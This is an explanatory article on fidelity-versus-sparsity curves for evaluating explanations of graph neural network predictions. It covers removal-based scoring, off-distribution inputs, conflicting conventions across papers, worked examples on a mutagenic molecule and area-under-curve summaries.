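# Fidelity-versus-sparsity curves: scoring explanations by removal, and the problem of off-distribution inputs

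## What an explanation claims and how removal tests it

A fidelity-versus-sparsity curve is a way to score explanations of a machine-learning model's output. Each explanation ranks the parts of one input, such as the pixels of an image or the bonds of a molecule, by their importance for that output. An evaluator deletes the top-ranked parts, reruns the model on the remainder and records how much the output changes, then repeats this with smaller and larger deletions. A large change counts in the ranking's favour. Researchers use these curves to compare explanation methods, especially for graph neural networks, where usually nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

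Most of the models are classifiers, which take an input, return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, and predict the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the known labels of many examples. People can't tell from these numbers why the model made a particular prediction. An explainer is a method that tries to supply a reason afterwards by scoring how important each part of the input was to one output.

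A graph neural network is a model for data in the form of graphs, which are nodes connected by edges. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as its atom type. In every layer, each node collects its neighbours' lists along the edges, averages them with its own, and applies learned weights to the result to get a new list. This process is called message passing. After three layers, a node's list holds information from nodes up to three edges away. A pooling step then averages all the nodes' lists into one, and a final step turns that list into class probabilities.

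*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, used this design. The weights in the averaging depend on how many neighbours a node has, so any test that deletes a bond stops the messages along that bond and also changes the strength of the messages along the bonds next to it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that most explainers for graphs give every edge a score, and that someone must then choose a threshold to get a subgraph. This subgraph of top-scoring edges is the explanation. Its sparsity is the share of the graph it leaves out, so a sparser explanation is smaller.

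### The mutagenic molecule

The standard example in this literature is MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. Suppose a trained network gives one of these molecules a high probability of being mutagenic. Chemists generally attribute the mutagenic label to an NO2 group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygens) on a benzene ring. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of graph explainers, treats the ring and the group together as the best possible explanation of such a molecule. *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced an early general-purpose explainer for graphs, also counts NH2 groups. *XGNN* (2020) accepts the same chemistry but states that MUTAG has no ground truth for explanations. These two positions are consistent because the chemistry explains why a compound causes mutations but doesn't establish what a particular network computes.

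An explanation of "mutagenic" could have any of three targets: human judgement (the atoms an expert would mark), the true cause of the label (whatever in the compound causes mutations in the bacterium), or the model's reliance (how much its output depends on each part of the input). In the NO2 case, human judgement and true cause probably coincide because the chemistry is well established, but the model's reliance can differ from both. If most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data happened to share a harmless side chain, a network could reach high accuracy by detecting that side chain. An explanation that highlighted the NO2 group would then be right about the chemistry but wrong about what the network relies on.

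*GNNInterpreter* (2022) directly tests whether one network relies on the chemical cause of mutagenicity. The test graphs contained zero to five NO2 groups, with 1,000 graphs for each count, and the paper concludes that the network detects the number of groups when it predicts "mutagen". That would mean the network relies on the true cause, although the graphs were NO2 groups on a random six-node scaffold and hardly resemble molecules. In *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), an explanation that contained only the NO2 group, or only the aromatic ring, was not enough for the network to predict "mutagenic". The findings are compatible, since the networks differ and a lone group is a different input from a group on a scaffold. But they show that we can't infer what a network relies on from chemistry alone.

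A picture of an explanation cannot show whether the explanation is correct, because that depends on what the network used. *GNNX-BENCH* shows the output of several explainers on a mutagenic molecule. Some found fragments of the ring and the NO2 group, and many also highlighted bonds elsewhere in the molecule. Those extra bonds are mistakes by the chemist's standard, but highlighting them is correct if the network used them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. A human who grades explanations against the outline of the car will mark down an explainer for highlighting the road, even when the road contributed to the classification.

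Researchers usually call an explanation plausible if it agrees with people's judgment and faithful if it agrees with how the model works. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) draws much the same distinction between phenomenon-focused and model-focused explanations. The fidelity-versus-sparsity curve is a faithfulness measure. It is meant to measure what the model relies on, so a ranking that a chemist would reject can still score high. Li and colleagues argue against using human-made answer keys to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasons would not need an explainer.

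Measurements show the same division. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected texts in which annotators had marked the passages that support each label, and compared ways of ranking words for one accurate classifier of film reviews. Attention weights, which the network uses internally to combine words, matched the annotators' marks better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and a random ranking 0.259. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest cut the probability of the predicted class by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. LIME builds its scores from altered inputs, so a test that alters inputs may favor it. Even so, choosing the method that agreed better with people would have meant choosing the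 one whose top-ranked words had less effect on the model.

### Typical and untypical inputs

The removal test assumes that if the output depends on a part of the input, removing that part should change the output. But the reduced input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

The training distribution is the population that the training examples come from. For MUTAG, it consists of whole molecules that obey the rules of chemical bonding. Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on new examples from the same population, so inputs that almost never occur there have almost no effect on the result. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy could return any probabilities for three loose atoms, and its accuracy would still be 95 per cent. Training does not make those probabilities reliable either, because it corrects errors only on the training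 examples. An ordinary classifier still gives a prediction for the loose atoms, because its probabilities must add up to one.

Less bizarre inputs can also cause trouble. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested explanations of a scene classifier's outputs on MIT Places, the photograph collection it was trained on, and on another collection, SUN397. Rankings based on the classifier's gradients (its sensitivity to tiny changes in each pixel) at first beat a random ranking on MIT Places and did worse than random on SUN397. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 photographs lying outside the training data. This is plausible, though they did not isolate that cause with a separate control. If they are right, the photographs were outside the training data even before anything was removed from them.

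### From flipped pixels to graphs

The work that led to the present curves began with handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) devised an explainer that passes the output score backwards through a network, layer by layer, to give every pixel a share of it. To check the shares, they flipped pixels from black to white and white to black in images given to a network with 99.2 per cent accuracy. The prediction for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero.

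Many of the high-scoring pixels were blank background. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the gaps on its left side, and flipping the top-ranked pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, so Bach and colleagues refused to grade explanations against the outline of the digit.

Their experiment was also less exposed than most to the problem of off-distribution inputs. They had trained the network on digits with 10 per cent random black and white specks, so it had already seen scattered flipped pixels, and a 3 with its gaps filled in is an ordinary 8. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite to flip to. Bach and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

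Samek and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, applied the test to colour photographs. They ranked squares of nine by nine pixels by relevance, replaced them with random values starting with the most relevant, and recorded the fall in the class score at each step. After 100 squares they had replaced 15.7 per cent of the image. They summarised each curve by its average fall and compared it with the curve for a random order. Their own group's explainer scored best on all three datasets. They argued that the test did not unfairly favour it, since the test assumes only that a good ranking puts the relevant regions first.

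Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two versions of the test that image researchers still recognise. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed, and it drops early if the ranking is good. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so it should rise early. They acknowledged a weakness in both versions, which is that the fill or the shape of the hole can itself act as evidence for a class. For example, an oval patch on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict "balloon".

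For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined comprehensiveness as how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency as how much it falls when only those words are kept. They credited both ideas to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues. Following Samek and colleagues, they measured at several sizes, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score, which confuses many first-time readers.

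Pope and colleagues introduced the terms "fidelity" and "sparsity" to graph research in 2019. They defined fidelity as the drop in accuracy after hiding every node with an importance above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sparsity was one minus the share of nodes that the explainer highlighted for either of two classes. They reported a single number per measure for each explainer instead of a curve, and their results show why that was not enough. On graphs of objects in photographs, where the task was to tell country from city, a gradient method had the best fidelity, 0.40, and contrastive excitation backpropagation had the worst, 0.07. But the gradient method's sparsity was about 12 per cent, against 59 per cent for the other, which means it had highlighted nearly nine tenths of the nodes. Hiding that much of a graph will lower most classifiers' accuracy, even if the explainer ranks the nodes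 poorly.

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) plots fidelity against sparsity for each explainer, so that explainers can be compared at equal sizes, because smaller explanations tend to have less effect when removed. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) recommend the same in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. The survey's revised text credits Pope and colleagues with sparsity and with the removal score, which it calls fidelity plus (Fid+). It also describes fidelity minus (Fid−), the fall in output when only the explanation remains. Fid+ on graphs corresponds to comprehensiveness on text, and Fid− to sufficiency. Yuan and colleagues insist that explanations should identify features that are important "for the model, not our humans".

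However, these names vary across papers. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) uses "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity plus, the reverse of the usage in *ERASER*. Fidelity-versus-sparsity curves are also easy to confuse by name with the sparsity and reconstruction plots for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal activity through a learned dictionary of features. Those plots compare whole trained dictionaries and don't involve removing ranked parts.

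Removal scores remain the default for evaluating graph explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth tabulate how 19 earlier papers evaluated such explanations. By their count, 16 measured sufficiency, and 14 of those 16 did not account for off-distribution inputs.

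## How the curve is computed, step by step

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs a trained model, a set of test graphs, an explainer and a list of sparsity levels, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. For a model that classifies whole graphs, with edges as the parts to remove, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a complete test graph. Note the predicted class and its probability.
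2. Run the explainer to get a score for every edge.
3. Sort the edges from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Take the first sparsity level and cut the ranking there. At sparsity 0.8, the explanation is the top 20 per cent of the edges.
5. Build two reduced graphs: the complete graph without the explanation, and the explanation alone.
6. Run the unchanged model on both. Note the probability of the class from step 1, even if another class now has a higher one.
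7. Subtract each of these probabilities from the original probability.
8. Do the same for every test graph and average the differences. This gives one point on each of two curves.
9. Go back to step 4 with the next sparsity level. After the last level, plot the averages against sparsity.

The curve depends on the order of the scores, not their size. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) relies on this to compare explainers whose scores have different scales. Because every cut uses the same ranking, the explanation at sparsity 0.9 is always part of the explanation at 0.8.

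With 100 test graphs and five levels, the evaluator runs the explainer 100 times and the model 1,100 times: once on each complete graph, and twice per graph at each level. If the explainer is slow, its runs take longer than the model's. In *GNNShap*, Akkas and Azad (2024) left out SubgraphX, which searches through many candidate subgraphs, because it needed more than 6,000 seconds to explain 15 predictions.

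Step 5 hides a choice, since an evaluator can delete an edge or leave it in place with weight zero.

### Definitions

Let E be the set of edges in a graph and S the set of edges in the explanation. The bars in |E| and |S| mean "the number of". Then:

Sparsity = 1 − |S| / |E|

Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the complete graph. The two fidelity scores are:

Fid+ = average of [p(complete graph) − p(graph without S)]

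Fid− = average of [p(complete graph) − p(S alone)]

Fid+ should be high and Fid− low. Both can be negative, since the probability sometimes rises when edges go.

Small graphs can't match every sparsity level exactly. A graph with seven edges can have a sparsity of 0.71 or 0.86 but not 0.8. Gui and colleagues therefore define the sparsity of a whole test set as the average over its graphs.

The definitions also fix both ends of the curves. At sparsity 0 the explanation is the whole graph, so Fid− is zero and Fid+ is the drop from the complete graph to a graph with no edges. At sparsity 1 the explanation is empty, so Fid+ is zero and Fid− equals that drop. Perfect and random rankings therefore score the same at both ends, and explainers can differ only at the sparsities in between.

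### A molecule with ten bonds

In an invented example, a two-class model gives a molecule with 10 bonds a 0.95 probability of being "mutagenic". An explainer ranks the bonds, and the evaluator tests three sparsity levels.

| Sparsity | Bonds in the explanation | Output without them | Fid+ | Output with only them | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
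| 0.5 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Removing the top bond lowers the model's score by 0.25, and removing the next lowers it by another 0.30. Removing the three bonds after that lowers it by only 0.05 in total. If these drops reflect reliance, the model relies heavily on the top two bonds, and the Fid+ curve shows that the explainer was right to rank them highest.

The Fid− column shows that the top two bonds, though necessary for the prediction, are not sufficient. Keeping only those two gives an output of 0.45, which is no longer a prediction of "mutagenic", while keeping the top five gives 0.80. The prediction therefore also seems to depend on some of the other three bonds. Removing those three barely changed the Fid+ curve because most of the probability was already gone by then.

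The opposite pattern also occurs. Graph-SST2, one of the datasets in *FlowX*, consists of sentences converted to graphs and labelled by sentiment. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords can be enough for a prediction there, but that changing the prediction requires removing many words, because the sentences repeat the same sentiment. A good explanation of such a sentence would have a low Fid− and a low Fid+ at high sparsity.

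Most plots put sparsity on the horizontal axis, with the smallest explanations on the right. The Fid+ curve of the invented molecule then slopes down (0.60, 0.55, 0.25) and its Fid− curve slopes up (0.15, 0.50, 0.65). Most explainers' curves slope this way, so the slope is weak evidence of quality. The useful comparison is between the heights of different explainers' curves at the same sparsity.

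### Probability or accuracy

There is a second version of both scores, which uses accuracy instead of probability:

Fid+ (accuracy) = accuracy on complete graphs − accuracy on graphs without their explanations

Fid− (accuracy) = accuracy on complete graphs − accuracy on explanations alone

The fidelity score that Pope and colleagues brought to graph research was accuracy-based. For a single graph, this version shows only whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. Suppose the invented molecule really is mutagenic. Its accuracy-based Fid+ is 0 at sparsity 0.9, because an output of 0.70 is still a correct prediction, and 1 at both 0.8 and 0.5, even though the outputs there differ (0.40 and 0.35).

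The two versions can rank explainers in opposite orders. In a hypothetical set of ten mutagenic molecules, each has an output of 0.95. Removing explainer A's top bonds lowers every output to 0.55. Removing explainer B's top bonds lowers three outputs to 0.45 and leaves the other seven unchanged.

| | Fid+ (probability) | Fid+ (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.40 | 0.0 |
| Explainer B | 0.15 | 0.3 |

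A does much better than B on probability, but B does better on accuracy. Both results are correct. The bonds selected by A matter in every molecule, but the original predicted probabilities were high enough that removing those bonds didn't change the predicted class.

The probability version seems better for measuring reliance. The accuracy version needs the true labels, and it mixes the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. If the model misclassifies the full graph but gets the reduced one right, that graph contributes −1 to Fid+, even though the removed edges may be what drove the original prediction. Akkas and Azad note that the probability version can also be computed for the true class, but they use the predicted class because they aim to explain the model's behaviour.

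### What counts as a part

Explainers for graphs usually score edges. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* that this is because a graph neural network makes its decisions from messages passed along edges. Some explainers instead score nodes or node features, such as the numbers that describe an atom. The procedure is the same, with the number of nodes or features in place of |E|.

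*FlowX* uses a finer unit, the message flow, which is the route a message takes through the network's layers. In a three-layer network, a flow can run from one atom to a second, then a third, then a fourth. Gui and colleagues score each flow by its effect on the output. They can't remove one flow alone, because flows share edges, so they block one edge in one layer, which stops every flow that uses it there, and divide the change in output equally among the flows they have just stopped. They continue in random order until no edges are left, and repeat the process with about 50 different orders.

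All explainers' scores are converted to edge scores so that they can be shown on the same plot. For explainers that score flows, an edge's score is the sum of the scores of all flows that pass through it. For explainers that score nodes, it is the average of the scores of the two nodes the edge connects.

These conversions lose information. Gui and colleagues give the example of a congested crossroads with two roads leading in and two leading out. Edge scores can mark all four roads as important, but they can't show which way the cars turn, which a planner would need to know to build an overpass. Explainers that score nodes did relatively badly on a synthetic dataset built on this idea, and Gui and colleagues attribute this to the conversion. A low curve for a node-based explainer may therefore partly reflect the conversion to edge scores.

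Sparsity also depends on which edges are counted. Many models predict a label for a single node, such as the topic of one paper in a citation network. For these models, E contains the edges around that node, out to as many steps as the model has layers. Akkas and Azad dropped the edges that carry no message to the node within that number of layers. On Cora, a citation network, this cut the average from 124 edges to 46. The same ten-edge explanation has a sparsity of about 0.92 with the larger count and 0.78 with the smaller one.

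The number of edges also depends on whether each direction is counted separately. Bajaj and colleagues list 4,460 edges for a synthetic graph called BA-Community. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) lists 8,920, twice as many, presumably because it counts each edge once in each direction. This makes no difference to sparsity if both directions are always kept or removed together, but "the top ten edges" could mean anything from five connections to ten.

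### Explainers that return no ranking

Step 4 requires a ranking of edges that can be cut anywhere, which SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer don't provide. SubgraphX returns a connected subgraph. PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's behaviour on altered graphs and returns a set of nodes.

Bajaj and colleagues handled this by taking all the edges inside the returned subgraph, or between the returned nodes, as the explanation. They acknowledge in their appendix that they could not fully control the sparsity of these explanations, so they compared samples with similar sparsity. This compromise is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison because if an explainer returns small subgraphs for some molecules and large ones for others, different points on its curve describe different molecules. A bend in the curve might then come from the molecules rather than the explanations.

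Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, avoid the problem by growing the subgraph one edge at a time, with each new edge connected to the part already chosen. The order in which they add edges can serve as a ranking, and every cutoff gives a connected explanation. They also object to ranking edges separately. Edges can work against each other, so a subgraph's importance is not simply the sum of its edges' scores, and the ten best single edges need not be the best set of ten. The standard procedure can't correct this, because it tests only the sets that the ranking produces.

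### Words and tables

For text, the unit is a word or phrase. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use a sentence about a company that reported strong earnings for the quarter. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, scored the sentence's sentiment at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. To neutralize the phrases, they deleted "strong" and replaced "earnings" with "financial statement" and "for this quarter" with "for this year". With all three changes, the score was −0.04. They then divided the 0.98 difference among the phrases, giving 0.95 to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter".

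These scores rank the phrases. To get the curve, an evaluator would replace "strong" first, then "strong" and "earnings" together, and record the sentiment score each time. With three phrases, the curve has only two points between its ends.

In tabular data the unit is a column. A model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan might take income, age and number of missed payments, and the evaluator removes the top-ranked columns for each applicant. Most such models need a number in every column, so the evaluator must fill each gap with a value such as the column's average.

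### Removing from the top or from the bottom

Researchers who work on images often describe the test by its order of removal, as "most relevant first" or "least relevant first".

These are the two fidelity curves under other names. The evaluator removes the most relevant edges first for the Fid+ curve and the least relevant first for the Fid− curve. For example, removing the five lowest-ranked bonds from the invented molecule leaves the five highest-ranked, which are the explanation at sparsity 0.5 and give an output of 0.80. Similarly, removing the bottom 30 per cent of the edges leaves the explanation at sparsity 0.3.

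The two orders therefore test different parts of the ranking, and an explainer can do well on one and badly on the other. Fid− at low sparsity tests whether the explainer ranks edges that don't matter at the bottom, while Fid+ at high sparsity tests whether it ranks the most important edges at the very top.

Some explainers give negative scores to edges that push the model away from its prediction, which complicates the ranking. Akkas and Azad recommend ranking by absolute value, which puts a strongly negative edge near the top. Removing such an edge raises the probability and so lowers Fid+ as defined above. Ranking by signed value would put the same edge at the bottom, where removing it would lower Fid−, possibly below zero.

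### Conventions that differ between papers

The words "fidelity" and "sparsity" do not mean the same thing everywhere. The table lists the quantities that five works compute.

| Work | Name of the score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | Fidelity+ | Fall in probability when the explanation goes | Higher |
| Gui and colleagues | Fidelity− | Fall in probability when only the explanation stays | Lower |
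| Bajaj and colleagues, Lu and colleagues | Fidelity | Fall in probability when the explanation goes | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Fidelity | Fall in probability when the explanation goes | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Inverse fidelity | Accuracy on the explanation alone, minus accuracy on the complete graph | Higher |
| Akkas and Azad | Fidelity+ | Size of the change, up or down, when the explanation goes | Higher |
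| Akkas and Azad | Fidelity− | Size of the change, up or down, when only the explanation stays | Lower |

"Fidelity" with no plus or minus usually means the removal score, Fid+. The inverse fidelity of Li and colleagues is the accuracy version of Fid− with its sign reversed, so higher is better. On Cora, with a standard graph network, they report −0.479 for PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score edges, and −0.024 for GraphMask, which learns which edges it can drop from each layer. This means the model's accuracy fell by 48 percentage points when given only PGExplainer's explanations, and by about 2 points with GraphMask's. A reader who assumes lower is better would wrongly choose PGExplainer.

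Akkas and Azad take absolute differences, so a rise in probability counts the same as a fall. This fits their ranking by absolute value, but it means their scores are never negative and cannot be compared directly with signed scores. For example, if removal lowers one prediction by 0.2 and raises another by 0.2, the signed average is 0 and theirs is 0.2.

Bajaj and colleagues define sparsity as 1 − |S|/|E| in their main text, but their appendix inverts the fraction, giving 1 − |E|/|S|. For two bonds out of ten, the correct formula gives 0.8 and the inverted one gives −4. The inversion is surely a misprint, since the sentence before it describes the right quantity, but anyone who copies the appendix formula into code will get sparsities that are never above zero.

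Papers also differ in which graphs they average over. Bajaj and colleagues compute fidelity only for graphs with the positive label, which in their mutagenicity data are the mutagenic compounds. An average over all compounds could be quite different if the model classifies molecules as non-mutagenic mainly because of features they lack.

RCExplainer, by Bajaj and colleagues, is easy to confuse with the RC-Explainer in the plots of Gui and colleagues. The latter is a different method, developed by another team, that uses reinforcement learning.

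### Published curves

The curves in *GNNShap* are a useful example because Akkas and Azad also print some of the values. Their explainer estimates the Shapley value of each edge. This is the average change in the model's output when that edge is added, taken over every possible order of adding the edges one by one to an empty graph. There are far too many orders to try, so GNNShap runs the model on 10,000 to 50,000 random subsets of the edges and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs.

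They tested it on the first 100 test nodes of six datasets, leaving out nodes with fewer than two edges, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows their results for Cora. Fid+ is calculated for the ten highest-ranked edges, and Fid− at sparsity 0.3, which keeps the top 70 per cent of edges.

| Explainer | Fid+ (higher is better) | Fid− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNShap, 10,000 subsets | 0.206 | 0.009 |
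| SVXSampler | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| GraphSVX | 0.178 | 0.074 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| Saliency | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| PGExplainer | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| OrphicX | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.030 |

GNNShap is best on both scores. Its Fid− curve is also the lowest at every sparsity level on all six datasets. Its Fid+ score is the highest on every dataset except PubMed, another citation network, where GraphSVX scores 0.138 and GNNShap 0.136.

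The other rows show why one score is not enough. GraphSVX, an earlier method based on Shapley values, ranks third on Fid+ but last on Fid−. It finds important edges well but often puts other edges that matter in the bottom 30 per cent. Saliency, which uses gradients, ranks in the middle on Fid+ and second on Fid−.

SVXSampler helps explain this. It is a version of GraphSVX that Akkas and Azad built inside their own software, and it also uses 10,000 subsets. It differs from GNNShap mainly in drawing only very small and very large subsets, while GNNShap draws from all sizes. Its Fid+ is almost the same as GNNShap's, but its Fid− is about seven times as high. The choice of subsets therefore seems to affect the bottom of the ranking far more than the top.

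Like LIME, GNNShap builds its scores from altered inputs, so the test may favour it. Akkas and Azad did not include a random ranking, so we can't tell from their results whether GNNExplainer's Fid+ of 0.032 is better than the score from removing ten edges at random.

Akkas and Azad also use different scales for size in the two columns, plotting Fid− against sparsity but Fid+ against the number of edges removed. Ten edges are about 6 per cent of the average neighbourhood in Cora, 40 per cent in CiteSeer and 1 per cent in their Facebook dataset, so the Fid+ values are hard to compare across datasets. They write that removing the least important 70 per cent of the edges usually changes "prediction accuracy" by only 2 per cent, but the quantity they plot is, by their definition, a change in probability.

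Training objectives may also help explain which methods win in other published curves. Bajaj and colleagues report that RCExplainer has the highest fidelity at every sparsity level on two sets of molecules and one synthetic dataset. They trained it to find edges whose removal moves a graph across one of the model's decision boundaries, which is close to what fidelity measures. Gui and colleagues trained one version of FlowX for removal and another for keeping only the explanation. The removal version had the best Fid+ curves, and the other had the best Fid− curves on every dataset except Graph-SST2, where RC-Explainer beat it.

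However, training an explainer for what the test measures does not guarantee the best score. Bajaj and colleagues also built a variant of RCExplainer that ignores the decision boundaries and trains directly for a large fall in probability after removal, and it scored clearly lower than the full method. So RCExplainer's high curve probably reflects something about how it finds edges, as well as its training goal.

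The method in *GOAt* involves no training. Lu and colleagues write the network's output as a sum of products and divide each product equally among its factors. If a product has the value 10 and contains three edges, each edge gets 10/3. They report higher fidelity than all the earlier explainers at every sparsity level, on the same three datasets Bajaj and colleagues used.

That comparison may mix results from different networks. Lu and colleagues took the results for the earlier explainers from Bajaj and colleagues, and the two teams' networks do not seem to be the same. Bajaj and colleagues report a test accuracy of 0.91 on both the mutagenicity data and the synthetic data, while Lu and colleagues report 0.82 and 1.00. If the plotted curves do come from different networks, that difference may explain part of the gap between them. A model that starts with a probability of 0.99 can lose more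 than one that starts at 0.80, whichever edges the evaluator removes.

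## How explanation size and summary scores affect the reading

Fidelity scores mean little unless they are reported with the size of the explanation. Suppose the model's output for the invented ten-bond molecule falls to 0.30 when the evaluator removes every bond. An explanation consisting of the whole molecule then has a Fid− of 0 and a Fid+ of 0.65. A chemist would learn nothing from this explanation, yet both scores are better than those of the one-, two- and five-bond explanations.

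Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) write in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for comparing explainers of node predictions, that there is no "good" size for an explanation. In their view, explanations that are too small leave out important elements and so aren't sufficient, while those that are too big contain irrelevant edges and so aren't necessary. Very small explanations tend to have a poor Fid−, but adding irrelevant edges usually leaves Fid+ unchanged or raises it, so the evaluator has to limit the size separately.

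They describe three ways to do so. A sparsity cut keeps a fixed share of the edges, so the number of edges depends on the graph. A threshold keeps every edge that scores above a fixed value, so the number also depends on the explainer, since some explainers give even their best edges low scores. A top-k cut keeps a fixed number of edges (ten in their main comparisons). They prefer the top-k cut because people can take in only so many edges. But, as in the *GNNShap* tests, ten edges can be a large share of the neighbourhood in one dataset and a tiny share in another.

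### Equal sparsity is not equal treatment

Sparsity adjusts for the size of the graph, but the part that matters often doesn't grow with it. An NO2 group has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in any molecule. If a network relies only on those two bonds, the right explanation has a sparsity of 0.90 in a molecule with 20 bonds and 0.95 in a molecule with 40. Using 0.90 for both molecules adds two irrelevant bonds to the larger one's explanation, while using 0.95 drops one of the two important bonds from the smaller one's.

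Li and colleagues make the same complaint about predictions for single nodes. A sparsity of 50 per cent might not affect the prediction for a node with a large neighbourhood but might change it a lot for a node with a small one, so they consider it unfair to compare different data points at equal sparsity. Comparing two explainers on the same graphs is safer, since the same mismatch affects both. Even then, an averaged curve can mislead. Each graph's curve may have a sharp step at the size of its important part, and averaging many steps at different sparsities gives a gentle slope, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the model relies a little on each of many edges.

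Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, compare nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with one NO2 group, and p-dinitrobenzene, which has two. They argue that the true explanations for these molecules differ in size when the task is to detect at least one NO2 group. Excluding bonds to hydrogen, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds are two of the nine bonds in the first molecule (sparsity 0.78) and four of the twelve in the second (0.67).

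Either group in the second molecule is enough for a "yes", much like the repeated sentiment words in Graph-SST2. For a network that has learned the task perfectly, the two bonds of one group therefore give a Fid− near zero, but Fid+ also stays near zero until both groups are removed. The best explanation has two bonds according to Fid− and four according to Fid+.

### Why a larger explanation can score worse

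Fid+ usually rises as the explanation grows, but it can fall. Lu and colleagues imagine a two-class model in which NO2 groups are evidence for class *a* and carbon rings are evidence for class *b*. Removing the NO2 groups from p-dinitrobenzene sharply lowers the probability of *a*. Removing more bonds then breaks the ring, removing the evidence for *b*. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the probability of *a* rises again and Fid+ falls.

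Here is the argument with invented numbers, for a model that originally gives class *a* a probability of 0.95.

| Explanation | Output without it | Fid+ | Output with only it | Fid− | Fid+ minus Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both NO2 groups | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.99 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Both groups and half the ring | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Whole molecule | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

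The Fid+ curve falls as the explanation grows, even though the ranking here is excellent. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports similar bends in experiments. Plain Fid+ first rose and then fell as the experimenters deleted edges from explanations known to be correct, and on one dataset it peaked with half the correct edges missing.

Lu and colleagues state as a proposition that, for any graph and network, some sparsity maximises Fid+ minus Fid−. They omit the proof as obvious, and it is, because a graph has only finitely many subgraphs and one of them must have the largest difference. The difference itself has a simple meaning, since the original probability cancels out:

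Fid+ − Fid− = [p(complete graph) − p(graph without S)] − [p(complete graph) − p(S alone)] = p(S alone) − p(graph without S)

The best explanation by this measure is the one whose output exceeds the leftover graph's output by the most. EiG-Search ranks each graph's edges once, tries the top one, two, three and so on, and keeps the size that gives the largest difference for that graph. In the table above, this would select the two NO2 groups.

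However, the proposition doesn't guarantee that the best size is small. For the ten-bond molecule, the difference is −0.40 at sparsity 0.9, 0.05 at 0.8, 0.45 at 0.5 and 0.65 for the whole molecule, so the whole molecule scores highest of the four. Choosing the size by fidelity and then grading the result by fidelity is also somewhat circular, and it gives EiG-Search an advantage over explainers that must work at a fixed size. Other researchers try to infer the size of the true explanation from the curve.

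### Turning a curve into one number

A common summary is the area under the curve. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. The Fid+ values of the ten-bond molecule were 0.60, 0.55 and 0.25 at sparsities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9:

- From 0.5 to 0.8: 0.3 × (0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.1725
- From 0.8 to 0.9: 0.1 × (0.55 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.0400
- Total area: 0.2125

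Dividing the area by the width of the range, 0.4, gives a mean height of 0.53. A plain average of the three values is 0.47, because two of the points lie close together at the sparse end. From 0.8 to 0.9 alone, the mean height is 0.40. Areas are comparable only if they cover the same range. An author who picks the range after seeing the curves can change the result.

Two very different curves can also have the same area:

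| Sparsity | Fid+ of explainer A | Fid+ of explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Area | 0.16 | 0.16 |

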